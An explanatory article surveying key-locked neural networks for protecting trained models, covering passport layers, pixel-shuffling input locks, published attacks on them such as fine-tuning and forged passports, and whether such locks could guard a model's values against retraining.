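# Key-locked neural networks: how secret keys control the use of a model, and whether they could protect its values

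## What it means to lock a neural network with a key

A key-locked neural network is one that its owner has altered so that it does its task well only when the user supplies a secret, called the key. Most of the work comes from researchers who want to protect trained models as intellectual property, and most of it concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers use "key" loosely, for things as different as a string of random bits, a way of scrambling a picture, a few missing numbers or a phrase. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) state in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* that their key controls use and is not a cryptographic key.

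### Why a copied model works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The weights hold what the network has learned, while the network's design, called its architecture, is often public. When it is, anyone who copies the file of weights can load it into that architecture and run a model exactly as good as the owner's, without paying for the data, labelling or computing time.

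A thief can also change the copy by fine-tuning it, which means training it further from its existing weights. Fine-tuning is common practice. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) points out that people seldom train image networks from random weights, because a dataset on the scale of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, is difficult and expensive to make. The paper treats fine-tuning as an attack because it can overwrite what the owner has built into the weights, including a lock.

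How much an outsider can do depends on how the owner sells the model. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes two arrangements, in which the company either hands the buyer the whole model or keeps it on its own server and sells queries. A white-box attacker holds the weights and can inspect and change them, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Locks matter mainly against white-box attackers, because the owner of a model on a server can close an attacker's account. Wang and colleagues assume a strong white-box attacker who knows the exact architecture and may fine-tune the weights, prune them (delete those that contribute little) or attach extra modules, using a limited stock of data like the owner's. They leave out attackers who break into the hardware that stores the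 key.

### Watermarks and locks

Watermarks are a more common protection than locks. The owner trains a hidden mark into the model, such as a pattern in the weights or an unusual answer to a few chosen inputs, and later checks a suspect model for it. The mark only gives the owner evidence of theft, and the stolen model still works. A lock is meant to make the stolen copy useless to the thief.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues based their survey *Turn Passive to Active* (2023) on this distinction, which they took from an earlier taxonomy, *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* (2020). They call checking watermarks passive verification and locking models active authorisation control, and they list 17 active schemes. Nine of these only separate people who have the key from people who do not. The other eight also give each customer a separate identity, so that the owner can trace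 a leak. This matters because a single shared key no longer protects the model once a dishonest customer passes it on.

One of the eight schemes, DeepMarks by Chen and colleagues, does not fit cleanly into this sorting. It writes a customer's mark into the statistical distribution of the weights. Xue and colleagues credit it with authorisation control, but their description covers only tracing and proof of ownership, which is what a watermark does. They also wrote that all existing attacks targeted watermarks and that nobody had yet attacked locks. This was overstated, because *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020) and *Deep-Lock* (2020) had each tried to retrain a locked model without the right key. In both cases, however, the lock's designers ran the attack themselves, and a lock will face more dangerous opponents than its designers. For language models, the emphasis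 was still on ownership two years later. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) concentrates on fingerprinting, which means recognising a stolen model.

### Three conditions

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *IDEA*, state formally what a lock has to achieve. Let f be the original model and f′ the locked one, and let Acc(f, D) be the share of the images in a test set D that f classifies correctly. B is a set of ordinary images, A is the same set with the correct key embedded in each image, and N is the same set with wrong keys embedded. The lock must then satisfy three inequalities:

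- Fidelity: |Acc(f, B) − Acc(f′, A)| < ε₁
- Effectiveness: Acc(f, B) − Acc(f′, B) > ε₂
- Uniqueness: Acc(f, B) − Acc(f′, N) > ε₂

Here ε₁ is a small tolerance and ε₂ is a large drop. The locked model must be about as accurate as the original when given the key, and far less accurate, ideally no better than guessing, when given no key or any other key. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. Xu and colleagues report that a ResNet-18, a common image network, scored 93.58% on this set before locking. After locking, its authorised accuracy (with the right key) was 93.15%, and its unauthorised accuracy was 10.13% with no key and 9.69% with a wrong one.

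A locked model whose accuracy is well below chance is no better protected than one that answers at random, because its wrong answers can follow a pattern that a thief can reverse, and random answers have no such pattern. Xu and colleagues compared their lock with one called SSAT, which trains the model to give every ordinary image the label that comes after the correct one in the list. Without the key, SSAT scored 0.60% on CIFAR-10. A thief who tests a few labelled pictures will notice the pattern, move each answer back by one label and recover nearly all the accuracy.

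A network must be deliberately trained to work only with the correct key. *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) describes a lock in which a secret vector changes the strength of the signals between layers. When Yan first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with correct keys only, it scored 90.4% with a correct key, 90.1% with a wrong one and 81.8% with none, so the lock gave almost no protection. The training had not penalised good answers under a wrong key, and the later layers had become entirely insensitive to the key, which Yan calls key absorption. Yan then added an eleventh class, "reject", and trained the network to choose it whenever the key was wrong. Accuracy with a wrong key fell to zero, while accuracy with a correct key stayed at 90.3%.

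Tests with random wrong keys can also miss keys that are nearly right. When Xu and colleagues flipped single bits of the correct key, accuracy collapsed on the datasets of small images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the key has 1,024 bits, one wrong bit lowered accuracy by only about 4 percentage points, and it took 13 wrong bits to lower it by more than 40 points for all the networks. Nobody will guess a 1,024-bit key by luck, but a fair number of keys close to the correct one make the model work tolerably well.

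### Where the secret can sit

In many early schemes, the secret is a change to the input images. The owner trains the network on images altered in this way, for example by shuffling the pixels within each block, and the network then correctly classifies only images with the same change. The change can be tiny. *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away* (2021) used a small pattern in the bottom right corner of pictures of German traffic signs, and accuracy on pictures without the pattern was 1.3%. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021) instead scrambles the intermediate images that the network's layers compute. On CIFAR-10, the locked network's accuracy was 94.83% with the key and 9.94% without it, compared with 95.45% for an unprotected network.

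A key can also act at the normalisation step, which rescales the signals between layers, where a secret "passport" supplies the scaling numbers. Alternatively, the owner can encrypt or withhold some of the weights. Wang and colleagues define their key as a list of pairs (i, vᵢ), each giving the position of a weight and its true value. Locking sets the weights at those positions to zero, and unlocking restores their true values. The key can be short because a network's accuracy tends to depend on a small share of its weights.

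A chip can also hold the secret. It can store a key, or it can run part of the network inside an enclave, a protected part of the processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading its contents. With language models, the secret can be a password in the prompt, the text that the user types in.

Where the key is placed determines who handles it. If it is part of the input, every query must include it, so each customer needs the key or a device that applies it. If it is in a chip, the customer never needs to have the key itself, but the model then depends on that chip.

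### Four ways round a lock

The most direct attack is to find the key. Someone who has stolen the model can try keys on their own computer, where nobody counts the attempts. *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* concedes that an attacker might also improve a guess gradually by checking whether the accuracy or the loss gets better. The difficulty of guessing a key depends on how many keys work, as well as how many there are. In Yan's scheme, the owner holds a small secret set of basis vectors, and every combination of them is a valid key. An attacker who learns the basis can pick a combination at random. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one random pick gave 99.2% accuracy, and a search over 300 more brought almost no improvement.

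An attacker can also forge a substitute key, which need not resemble the original as long as the model works with it. Xu and colleagues simulated an eavesdropper who collects ordinary images together with their keyed versions and trains a second network to imitate the keying. On CIFAR-10, training on 500 such pairs gave an accuracy of 10.00%, which is chance level. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy rose to 56.84%, still well below 93%, but high enough above chance that the forged key was partly working.

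The third route is to ignore the key and retrain the network until it works on ordinary inputs. Attackers usually do this by fine-tuning, which they may combine with pruning or with replacing some of the layers. HPNN is an earlier lock that keeps its key in hardware. *Deep-Lock* cites results showing that an attacker with a tenth of the training data could fine-tune an HPNN-locked network to 78.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 82.43% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

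Finally, an attacker can copy an authorised model's behaviour without breaking the lock, by sending the model many inputs, recording its answers and training a new network on them. Jiang and colleagues note that this attack, called model extraction, needs only black-box access but a lot of suitable data, and that an owner can hinder it by limiting the number of queries. A paying customer who runs the model on their own computer with a valid key faces no such limit. A lock can meet all three conditions and still give no protection against extraction, because the conditions require the authorised copy to answer well.

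### The from-scratch baseline

Attack results usually come as a single accuracy, which means little without a from-scratch baseline. This baseline is the accuracy a thief could get by training a new network from random weights on the same data. Suppose a locked ten-class model scores 95% with its key and 10% without it, and a thief fine-tunes it on 1,000 labelled images and reaches 70%. If the baseline is 68%, stealing the model gained the thief only two percentage points, so the lock worked even though 70% is far above chance. If the baseline is 40%, the thief gained 30 points from the owner's work, despite falling well short of 95%.

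Designers of locks often judge an attack by comparing the attacked model with the original, when they should compare it with a model the attacker could train from scratch. *Deep-Lock* counts an attack as defeated when retraining fails to restore accuracy comparable to the original model's. Xu and colleagues also compare their fine-tuned models with the unprotected one, although they note that an attacker with as much data as the owner could train a model from scratch.

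Yan measured the baseline on a small MNIST network locked with the "reject" class. The simulated thief knew nothing about the key, removed the eleventh output and retrained only the last layer on a few labelled digits. Retraining the whole network instead gave almost the same result.

| Labelled images | Stolen model after fine-tuning | New network from scratch | Gain from the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
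| 50 | 97.9% | 64.8% | 33.1 points |
| 100 | 98.7% | 72.3% | 26.4 points |
| 500 | 98.8% | 88.9% | 9.9 points |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 93.4% | 5.6 points |
| 5,000 | 99.1% | 96.9% | 2.2 points |

The lock therefore failed badly against a thief with 50 images. Yan also names attackers with more than 5,000 labelled images as a fundamental limit of the scheme, since fine-tuning then restores nearly full accuracy. But these attackers gain the least from stealing the weights, because they could do almost as well by training a network from scratch. Some attacks on the same stolen weights do worse than training from scratch. When Yan kept only the network's first stage and trained a new classifier on top of it, accuracy was lower at every dataset size (58.8% against 64.8% with 50 images). MNIST is an easy task, and the gaps would be different on a harder one.

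### Locks on use and locks on retraining

The locks described so far are use locks, which stop people without the key from running the model well. A retraining lock leaves the model usable but makes it hard for outsiders to fine-tune. *Probe-Me-Not* (2024) pursues a related aim called applicability authorisation, which means keeping people from adapting a trained model to prohibited data or tasks. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) disrupts the fine-tuning process itself, making retraining harder but not impossible. Its locked model starts out about as good as the unlocked one, but training breaks down at a learning rate (the size of each training step) that the unlocked model tolerates. The unlocked model also reached the locked model's best result with 4.8 times fewer tokens, the pieces of text used as training data.

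The owner of a commercial model wants it to be useless to anyone without the key. A developer who wants to protect a model's values, meaning the dispositions that determine what it will and will not do and how it treats people, wants people without the key to be able to use the model freely but not change those values.

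## Passport layers: keys inside the normalisation step

In a passport layer, the secret determines the numbers that rescale the signals between one layer of a network and the next. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) designed these layers to settle disputes about who owns a model. In the extended version of *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, they proposed three ways to deploy them, one of which was a lock on use. Most of the published tests therefore measure whether an owner could win a dispute, not whether a thief could run the model. The same test can give a good result for the owner's claim and a bad one for the lock.

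Fan and colleagues set out to stop what they call an ambiguity attack, in which a thief calculates a second watermark for a watermarked model without changing its weights. The owner and the thief can then both pass the ownership check. The researchers forged a mark this way against an early watermark in about 50 seconds, without any training data, and the check accepted every bit of it. They argue that forgers can always do this if the model works equally well with any mark. They therefore made the model's accuracy depend on the mark, which is also what a developer would have to do to tie a model's values to its performance.

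### What the scale and bias do

A convolutional layer, the main component of most image networks, slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces one map of numbers, called a channel. Normalisation then subtracts the channel's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies two learned numbers:

x̂ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

The scale factor γ stretches or shrinks the channel's values, and flips their signs if γ is negative. The bias factor β shifts them up or down. Most of these networks then set all negative numbers to zero, so γ and β determine which parts of a channel reach the next layer. If γ has the wrong sign, the network tends to block the values it should pass on, and vice versa. When this happens in many channels, the later layers receive signals unlike any in training.

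An ordinary model file contains γ and β along with the other weights. A passport layer leaves them out and calculates them when the model runs:

γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ)

β = Avg(W ∗ P_β)

W stands for the layer's own filters, ∗ for the sliding operation, and P_γ and P_β for the passport, a pair of arrays with the same shape as the layer's normal input. The layer slides its filters over P_γ to produce one map per filter, then averages each map to get that channel's scale factor. It calculates the biases from P_β in the same way. A thief who copies the file has W but not the passport, so they cannot calculate the scale factors or biases.

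Fan and colleagues made their passports from 20 pictures. They fed the pictures to a trained network of the same design, recorded the maps each layer received, and picked one of the 20 recordings at random for each passport layer. By their count, N pictures and L passport layers give Nᴸ possible passports. With 20 pictures and three passport layers there are only 20³, or 8,000, so the secrecy depends on nobody learning which pictures the owner used.

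### Training and the sign loss

The owner fixes the passport before training the filters. The filters must learn both to pick out useful features from photographs and to turn the passport into scale and bias factors that suit those features. At each training step, the network classifies a batch of images using the factors calculated from the passport, and training changes the filter weights W to reduce the errors.

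Fan and colleagues add a second term, the sign loss, which writes a signature into the signs of the scale factors. The owner chooses a bit bᵢ, either +1 or −1, for each of the layer's C channels, and training also minimises

R = Σ max(γ₀ − γᵢbᵢ, 0)

where γ₀ is a small positive number, 0.1 by default. If the chosen bit is +1 and the factor is 0.25, the term is max(0.1 − 0.25, 0) = 0, so there is no penalty. If the factor is −0.05, the penalty is 0.15, and training pushes the factor upwards. Every factor therefore ends up with the chosen sign and at some distance from zero. Eight signs make one character of text, so a layer with 256 channels can hold 32 characters. Fan and colleagues wrote "this is an example signature" into AlexNet, an older and simpler image network, and it scored 90.89% on CIFAR-10. With the signs of a meaningless string in place of the right ones, accuracy fell to 11.44%.

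Random passports gave chance-level accuracy, about 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Fan and colleagues also tested a forger who has all the original training data, freezes the filters and searches for scale and bias factors that work. On CIFAR-10, this forger reached 84% with AlexNet and 70% with ResNet-18, compared with about 91% and 95% for the real passports.

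These gaps are useful in an ownership dispute, since a court can reject a claimant whose passport makes the model noticeably worse. But Fan and colleagues set the tolerated loss at 3% for AlexNet and 20% for ResNet-18 after seeing the results, so the thresholds fit the forgeries they had managed to make. For a use lock, 84% is worrying, and is less so only because a thief with the whole training set could train a better model from scratch.

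### One use lock and two ownership schemes

Only one of Fan and colleagues' three schemes locks the model against use without the passport. The network needs the passport for every prediction, so the owner gives it to each customer with the model. Using the passport adds about 10% to the running time. All customers share the same passport and must guard it.

The other schemes keep the passport private. The owner trains one set of filters to work with two sets of factors, usually called branches. One branch calculates its factors from the passport, and the other stores ordinary factors in the file. Customers receive only the ordinary branch, which runs without a key and so would work equally well for a thief. In a dispute, the owner puts the passport layers back, shows that the model still works, and reads the signature from the signs. One version also trains the model to give preset answers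 to a few trigger images, so that the owner can check a suspect model online before asking for its weights. Training a ResNet-18 took 116% longer with a private passport and 127% longer with trigger images as well, compared with 18% longer for the use lock.

Fan and colleagues then tried to destroy the signature by fine-tuning networks trained on CIFAR-10 to classify CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects in about a hundred categories. In the use-lock scheme, they recovered the complete signature each time. The fine-tuned ResNet-18 did less well on Caltech-101 than an unprotected network (72.13% against 78.98%), so the passport made the model somewhat harder to adapt. Pruning 60% of the weights lowered accuracy by 5 to 25 points but barely changed the signature. The trigger images were less robust. After a ResNet-18 was fine-tuned from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, it gave the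 agreed answer to only 12.5% of them. These experiments tested whether the marks survive, but not whether a thief who has the filters and no passport could get the network to run.

The sign loss also reduced accuracy, because it changes the same filters that the network uses to recognise pictures. Accuracy fell most with batch normalisation, which takes its means and standard deviations from batches of training images. For *CHIP* (2025), Xu, Cui and Chang retrained Fan and colleagues' two-branch design on CIFAR-100 with AlexNet, and the ordinary branch scored 32.70%, against 68.79% for an unprotected network. Zhang and colleagues had already found a remedy in *Passport-Aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection* (2020). They gave each branch its own means and standard deviations and placed a small two-layer network between the averaged passport signal and the factors, so that the filters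 no longer had to produce the right factors on their own. Their version scored 68.14% in the same retest. It releases only the ordinary branch, so it supports a claim of ownership but does not lock use.

### The attack by Chen and colleagues

*Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) studies a thief who has no passport. The thief has all the weights except the factors that the passport would supply, and at most a tenth of the training data. The passport layers are easy to find because they are the ones with factors missing.

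They first checked whether other working keys exist. They took a ResNet-18 with a single passport layer of 64 channels, set the scale factors to various patterns of +1 and −1, and retrained it on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Accuracy returned to nearly the original 94.70% whatever the starting pattern, although only about 60% of the signs matched the owner's. Many substitute keys therefore exist, and the remaining difficulty is finding one using only a few images.

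Ordinary training is bad at this because scale factors seldom change sign. Fan and colleagues noticed this and counted it as a strength. Their explanation is that as a channel's scale factor approaches zero, the channel's output nearly vanishes, and so does the gradient, which tells training how far and in which direction to change each number. Nothing then pushes the factor past zero. They had not proved this, but they had seen no exceptions. If a thief starts with a factor that has an unhelpful sign, training will probably not change that sign.

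Chen and colleagues got round the obstacle by putting a small network after the scale factors. All C factors of a layer go in together, pass through a hidden layer of C/8 units, and come out as corrections to the original values:

γ″ = γ + W₂ · LeakyReLU(W₁ · γ + b₁) + b₂

LeakyReLU is a standard function that shrinks negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. The final values now depend on the shared weights W₁ and W₂ as well as on γ, so one training step can move many factors at once and push some of them through zero. The attacker starts with every γ at 1 and every β at 0, keeps the filters frozen, and trains only the factors and the added network. After training, the attacker can copy the final γ″ and β into ordinary normalisation layers and discard the added network. For a layer of 512 channels, the added network uses about 66,000 weights to find 512 scale factors. The extra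 weights make the search easier by giving training more ways to reach a good set of factors.

The table gives results with 10% of the training data. "Factors alone" means the attacker trained γ and β directly, without the added network. Caltech-256 is a larger dataset related to Caltech-101, with about 256 categories.

| Network and dataset | Passport layers | Real passport | Factors alone | With added network | Accuracy lost |
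|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 90.20% | 83.62% | 88.16% | 2.04 points |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 10 | 75.05% | 70.73% | 73.26% | 1.79 points |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-101 | 10 | 70.90% | 57.17% | 66.89% | 4.01 points |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 10 | 55.43% | 24.93% | 47.85% | 7.58 points |

Chen and colleagues say in their summary that their attack lowers accuracy by less than 2 points using less than 10% of the data. That holds for only some of their networks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with one passport layer lost no accuracy, while one with 18 passport layers fell from 94.81% to 92.11%. The loss was larger on the Caltech sets, which have many categories and few pictures of each, but the stolen network still kept most of its accuracy.

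Training the factors alone restored a ResNet-18 to 70.73% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a tenth of the data, whereas Fan and colleagues' own forger reached at most 38% with all of it. The comparison is rough because the two experiments placed their passports in different layers, but Fan and colleagues had plainly underestimated a simple attack. The added network matters most when images are scarce. With 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, about ten per class, the attacker reached 70.12% with it and 53.91% without it. Chen and colleagues give no from-scratch baseline, but a network trained from random weights on so few images would almost certainly fall far short of 70%.

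The attacker's pictures need not come from the owner's training set. Chen and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 images for the owner and 10,000 for the attacker, and locked a ResNet-18 with ten passport layers. The network scored 93.12% with the real passport. The attacker's version scored 92.17% using all 10,000 images and 85.67% using 2,000. More than 90% of the forged signs differed from the owner's, so the attacker had found a different set of factors that worked almost as well.

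### How little the passport hides

The size of the secret goes a long way towards explaining these results. Fan and colleagues' ResNet-18 has one convolutional layer with 64 channels at the start, followed by four layers in each of four blocks, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. The number of channels is

64 + 4 × (64 + 128 + 256 + 512) = 3,904

Each channel has a scale and a bias, which makes 7,808 factors, or 9,600 with the normalisation layers that the shortcut connections between blocks normally have. The whole network has about 11.2 million weights. If every normalisation layer had a passport, the owner would withhold less than 0.1% of the model and hand over the rest, including all the filters, in working order. By default, Fan and colleagues put passports only in the last block, whose four main layers have 4,096 factors in total.

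A longer passport does not add protection. In most layers of the last block, P_γ is an array of 512 × 4 × 4 = 8,192 numbers, but averaging reduces its effect to 512 scale factors. The network uses only these factors, so a thief does not need to reconstruct the 8,192 numbers or even know that a passport exists.

A small secret can still be secure. A 256-bit encryption key is much smaller than any of these, and nobody can recover it by trial. But a nearly correct encryption key is useless and gives no hint of how close it is, while a nearly correct set of scale factors gives a network that is nearly right. Each small improvement in the factors lowers the loss a little, so a thief with a few thousand labelled pictures can find a working set by gradient descent, the ordinary method of training.

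### Steganographic Passport

Chen and colleagues suggested that designers either choose the positions of the passport layers with a secret key or move the secret from the weights to the activations, the signals that pass between layers. *Steganographic Passport* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach. Its passport factors act together with the function that sets negative signals to zero, on top of an additional pair of ordinary factors. An extra loss term ties the passport branch closely to the ordinary one. Any tampering with the passport or the weights should then cause a visible gap in accuracy between the branches.

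They also made the signature a hash of the owner's passport, meaning a short string that a standard one-way function calculates from it. Liu and colleagues (2023) had already done this in their trapdoor normalisation scheme, but in the earlier designs the owner could pick any text. A forger who invents a passport must now also make its hash agree with the signs in the network, which is not feasible. To license a customer, the owner hides the customer's identity picture inside a copy of the passport images (hence "steganographic") and can later extract it with a private key. The network does not need retraining for new customers.

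Customers receive the ordinary branch of the model, with the passport branch removed. The ordinary branch runs without a key, so Steganographic Passport is not a use lock, though it may still be useful as a licence.

Cui and colleagues tested it against the attack by Chen and colleagues. They gave the attacker both branches and 10% of the training data, but used the weaker form of the attack, which gives each scale factor its own small network and so cannot adjust the factors jointly. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers, that form reached only 83.92% accuracy, compared with 92.11% for the joint form. Cui and colleagues' results depended heavily on which network was attacked. On CIFAR-10, the forged passport branch reached 16.11% with AlexNet, which is close to guessing, and 92.87% with ResNet-18, about 2 points below the original. On CIFAR-100, it reached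 50.27% with ResNet-18, compared with 76.10% before the attack.

Cui and colleagues count even the 92.87% result as a successful defence, because they reject any claimant whose two branches differ by more than 0.05 points. That rule is sensible for a tribunal, but a thief has no reason to bring a claim to one. The protection also depended on the activation function. When they replaced the one in the ResNet-18 with LeakyReLU, the forged branch scored 91.93%, and with the sigmoid, another common function, it scored 17.76%.

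They also tried 100 times to forge a licence by planting a false identity in a customer's passport. No forgery met both of the owner's criteria, because the passport images became visibly different before the false identity was clear enough. After the model was fine-tuned on new datasets, the owner could still read 97% of the signature on average.

### CHIP

*CHIP* again locks the use of the model. Each customer receives a separate version that should work only with that customer's passport. Two changes make this possible.

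One is a chameleon hash, which has a secret trapdoor. Whoever knows the trapdoor can take any new passport and calculate a companion number, called a certificate, that makes the hash give the same output as before. With an ordinary hash, nobody can find two inputs that give the same output. The owner can therefore issue many different passports that all lead to the one signature in the network. For each customer, the owner leaves the filters unchanged and retunes only the small two-layer networks next to the factors. Making five customers' versions of a ResNet-18 took about ten minutes.

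The other change deals with passports that are nearly right. Xu, Cui and Chang found that the earlier designs often worked with the wrong passport, because filtering, averaging and the two-layer network together smooth out small differences. They added a direct path, a skip connection, from the passport to the factors:

γ = Ada(P_γ) + T(Avg(W ∗ P_γ))

T is the two-layer network, and Ada shrinks the passport to one number per channel. The second path now carries whatever the smoothing removes from the first. In a test with five customers on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, each customer's version worked about as well as the unprotected network when given its own passport, but none exceeded 21% accuracy with another customer's. Without the skip connection, one customer's passport gave 92.51% accuracy on another customer's model. Training took more than three times as long as for an unprotected model,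 and predictions took about a third longer.

Xu, Cui and Chang then tested their lock against forged passports. With a hundred random passports, AlexNet averaged 10.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a harder test, the attacker has a real passport and 30% of the training data, and looks for a very different passport that produces the same signature. These forgeries lowered accuracy by about 14 points on average, though AlexNet still reached 82.36% on CIFAR-10. This attacker can already run the model with the real passport, so the test bears on ownership and on tracing leaks. The same is true of the fine-tuning, transfer and pruning tests, which Xu, Cui and Chang judge mainly by how much of the signature survives.

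They applied the same forgery to the older schemes. Against Steganographic Passport on AlexNet with CIFAR-10, a forged passport gave 90.91%, whereas Cui and colleagues had held the Chen attack to 16.11%. The attacker had access to more than in the earlier test, including the real passport. The forgery failed only when its hash was compared with the signature. Only someone who wants to prove ownership has to pass that check, so it can expose a false owner but doesn't stop anyone from running the network.

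*CHIP* neither reports a test of the Chen attack nor cites it, although the three people who wrote it had all worked on *Steganographic Passport*, which did test the attack. Testing the attack on *CHIP* would show more about how well it works as a lock than any other experiment. There is good reason to expect the attack to do some damage. The skip connection changes how a passport becomes a set of scale and bias factors, but an attacker who learns the factors directly never uses the passport, and there are no more factors to learn than before. This is an inference from the design, and the closely coupled branches might make the search harder.

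No independent group appears to have published a test of either scheme. Xu, Cui and Chang retested Steganographic Passport in *CHIP*, but they had helped to design it. Yao, Song and Jin, in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, list passports as one of three families of watermark that an owner checks by inspecting the model, but they compare their own method only with marks written directly into the weights.

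*SEAL* (2025) extends the idea beyond image classifiers to low-rank adapters, pairs of small matrices that people train in place of a large model's full weights. The owner puts a secret passport matrix C between the two matrices, B and A, and folds C into them before release. A forger would have to split the released product into three matrices again, then find a second passport that performs almost as well with the same outer two. *SEAL* describes this as nontrivial. That is a weaker claim than it may sound, since Fan and colleagues had thought it impossible to forge a passport that kept the original accuracy, and Chen and colleagues came within a few points of that accuracy with a tenth of the data.

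## Image classifiers that need a secretly transformed input

With a lock on the input, a thief gets the complete, working network and lacks only the secret way of preparing pictures for it, whereas a passport lock leaves some of the model's numbers out of the file. MaungMaung AprilPyone and Hitoshi Kiya described a simple input lock in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*. They adapted it from a defence against adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong.

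### Shuffling pixels within blocks

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. AprilPyone and Kiya prepare every training picture in four steps:

1. Cut the picture into square blocks, M pixels on each side.
2. Write out each block's values in a row. With M = 4, a block has 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 values.
3. Rearrange the row in a random order generated from the key. Every block of every picture gets the same order.
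4. Put the blocks back where they came from.

They then train an ordinary ResNet-18 only on these pictures. A customer shuffles each picture with the same key before feeding it to the network. The network has no extra layers, so predictions take no noticeable extra time. An unprotected ResNet-18 scored 95.45%. The last three columns of the table show a thief's scores after retraining the locked network on 100, 500 or 1,000 pictures.

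| Block side | Right key | Wrong key | Ordinary pictures | 100 pictures | 500 pictures | 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.70% | 25.84% | 34.39% | 18.59% | 34.44% | 46.45% |
| 4 | 92.26% | 20.01% | 27.11% | 13.33% | 30.54% | 45.46% |
| 8 | 86.98% | 14.98% | 15.70% | 12.57% | 33.08% | 40.22% |

Larger blocks reduce the thief's accuracy more, but the largest ones also reduce the customer's accuracy by more than 8 points. At every block size, the thief still does better than the 10% that guessing would give. This is probably because the shuffle keeps each value within its block and preserves the block's total brightness, so a coarse grey version of the picture remains.

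Larger pictures keep much more of their structure after the transformation. Xu and colleagues rebuilt the lock for a ten-class subset of ImageNet, whose pictures measure 224 by 224 pixels. Even with blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, a grid of 28 by 28 blocks stays in place. With blocks of that size, the locked network scored 83.37% with the key and 48.93% on ordinary pictures. With blocks of 2 by 2, it scored 58.45% on ordinary pictures. An unprotected network scored 88.85%.

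### How hard the fine-tuning attack tried

The simulated thief in the table makes up a key, shuffles a few labelled pictures with it, and retrains the network for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. AprilPyone and Kiya conclude that the lock withstands this attack, since accuracy stays far below what the right key gives. But the attack was weak, because with 2-by-2 blocks, retraining on 500 pictures gave 34.44% accuracy, and feeding in ordinary pictures without retraining gave 34.39%. Retraining on 100 pictures made the stolen network worse. At the original batch size of 128, 30 epochs on 1,000 pictures come to about 240 training steps, compared with about 78,000 in the original training.

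A year later, the same two researchers attacked the same lock again in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* and got very different results. With the same network, block size and number of epochs, the thief reached 70.69% with 500 pictures and 78.01% with 1,000. The paper does not explain the change. It describes the thief as removing the key rather than forging one, which probably means the thief retrained the model on ordinary pictures.

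Neither paper gives a baseline for a network trained from scratch, but training one on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures gets roughly half of the test set right. By that estimate, the 2020 thief did slightly worse than the baseline and would have gained nothing from the theft, while the 2021 thief did about 25 points better. The lock was the same in both cases, so the 2020 thief's low accuracy was due more to a weak attack than to the lock.

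### Why 48! keys are fewer than they seem

With blocks of 4 by 4, the key is one of 48! possible orders, about 1.2 × 10⁶¹ or 2²⁰³, which is too many to try them all. Blocks of 2 by 2 have only 12! possible orders, about 479 million, which AprilPyone and Kiya concede is few enough to attack.

These counts measure the thief's work only if each trial reveals nothing more than whether the key is exactly right. The work depends more on key sensitivity, which is how sharply accuracy falls as the key departs from the true one. A key that differs from the true one by a single swap still puts 46 of the 48 values in the correct place. If accuracy with that key is also close to accuracy with the true one, the thief can use it to guide a search, as with passports.

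*Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) describes an attack on a network whose weights take only two values. The network's owner swaps columns of weights according to a key that a chip derives from tiny flaws in its own manufacture. For each bit of the key, the attacker tries both values and keeps the one that makes the network slightly more accurate. The number of trials therefore grows in proportion to the key's length, and the whole attack takes a couple of minutes. Trying every key would instead double the work with each extra bit.

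AprilPyone and Kiya tried a similar search on their own lock. It starts from a random order, swaps two positions, measures accuracy on some labelled pictures, and undoes the swap if accuracy has fallen. It does this once for each of the 1,128 pairs of positions. On blocks of 4 by 4, the search reached 25.66% accuracy, little better than the 20.15% average for random keys. A random order puts only one of the 48 values in the right place on average, and swapping two barely changes the result. A thief may well be able to search from a nearly right key, but would first have to find one.

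The search did much better against two other transforms, which the same researchers introduced in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*. The key is a list of 48 bits that marks some of the positions in a block. One transform turns each marked value x into 255 − x, as in a photographic negative. The other, called FFX, encrypts the marked values with a password. Both have 2⁴⁸ keys. The search reached 37.44% accuracy on the negative transform and 80.97% on FFX, where the right key gave 92.29%. The password doesn't make FFX more secure, because only the marked positions matter. The search swaps bits without changing how many positions are marked, so it could not have found the true key unless it started with the right number. The 80.97% therefore probably came from a key that was close to the true one.

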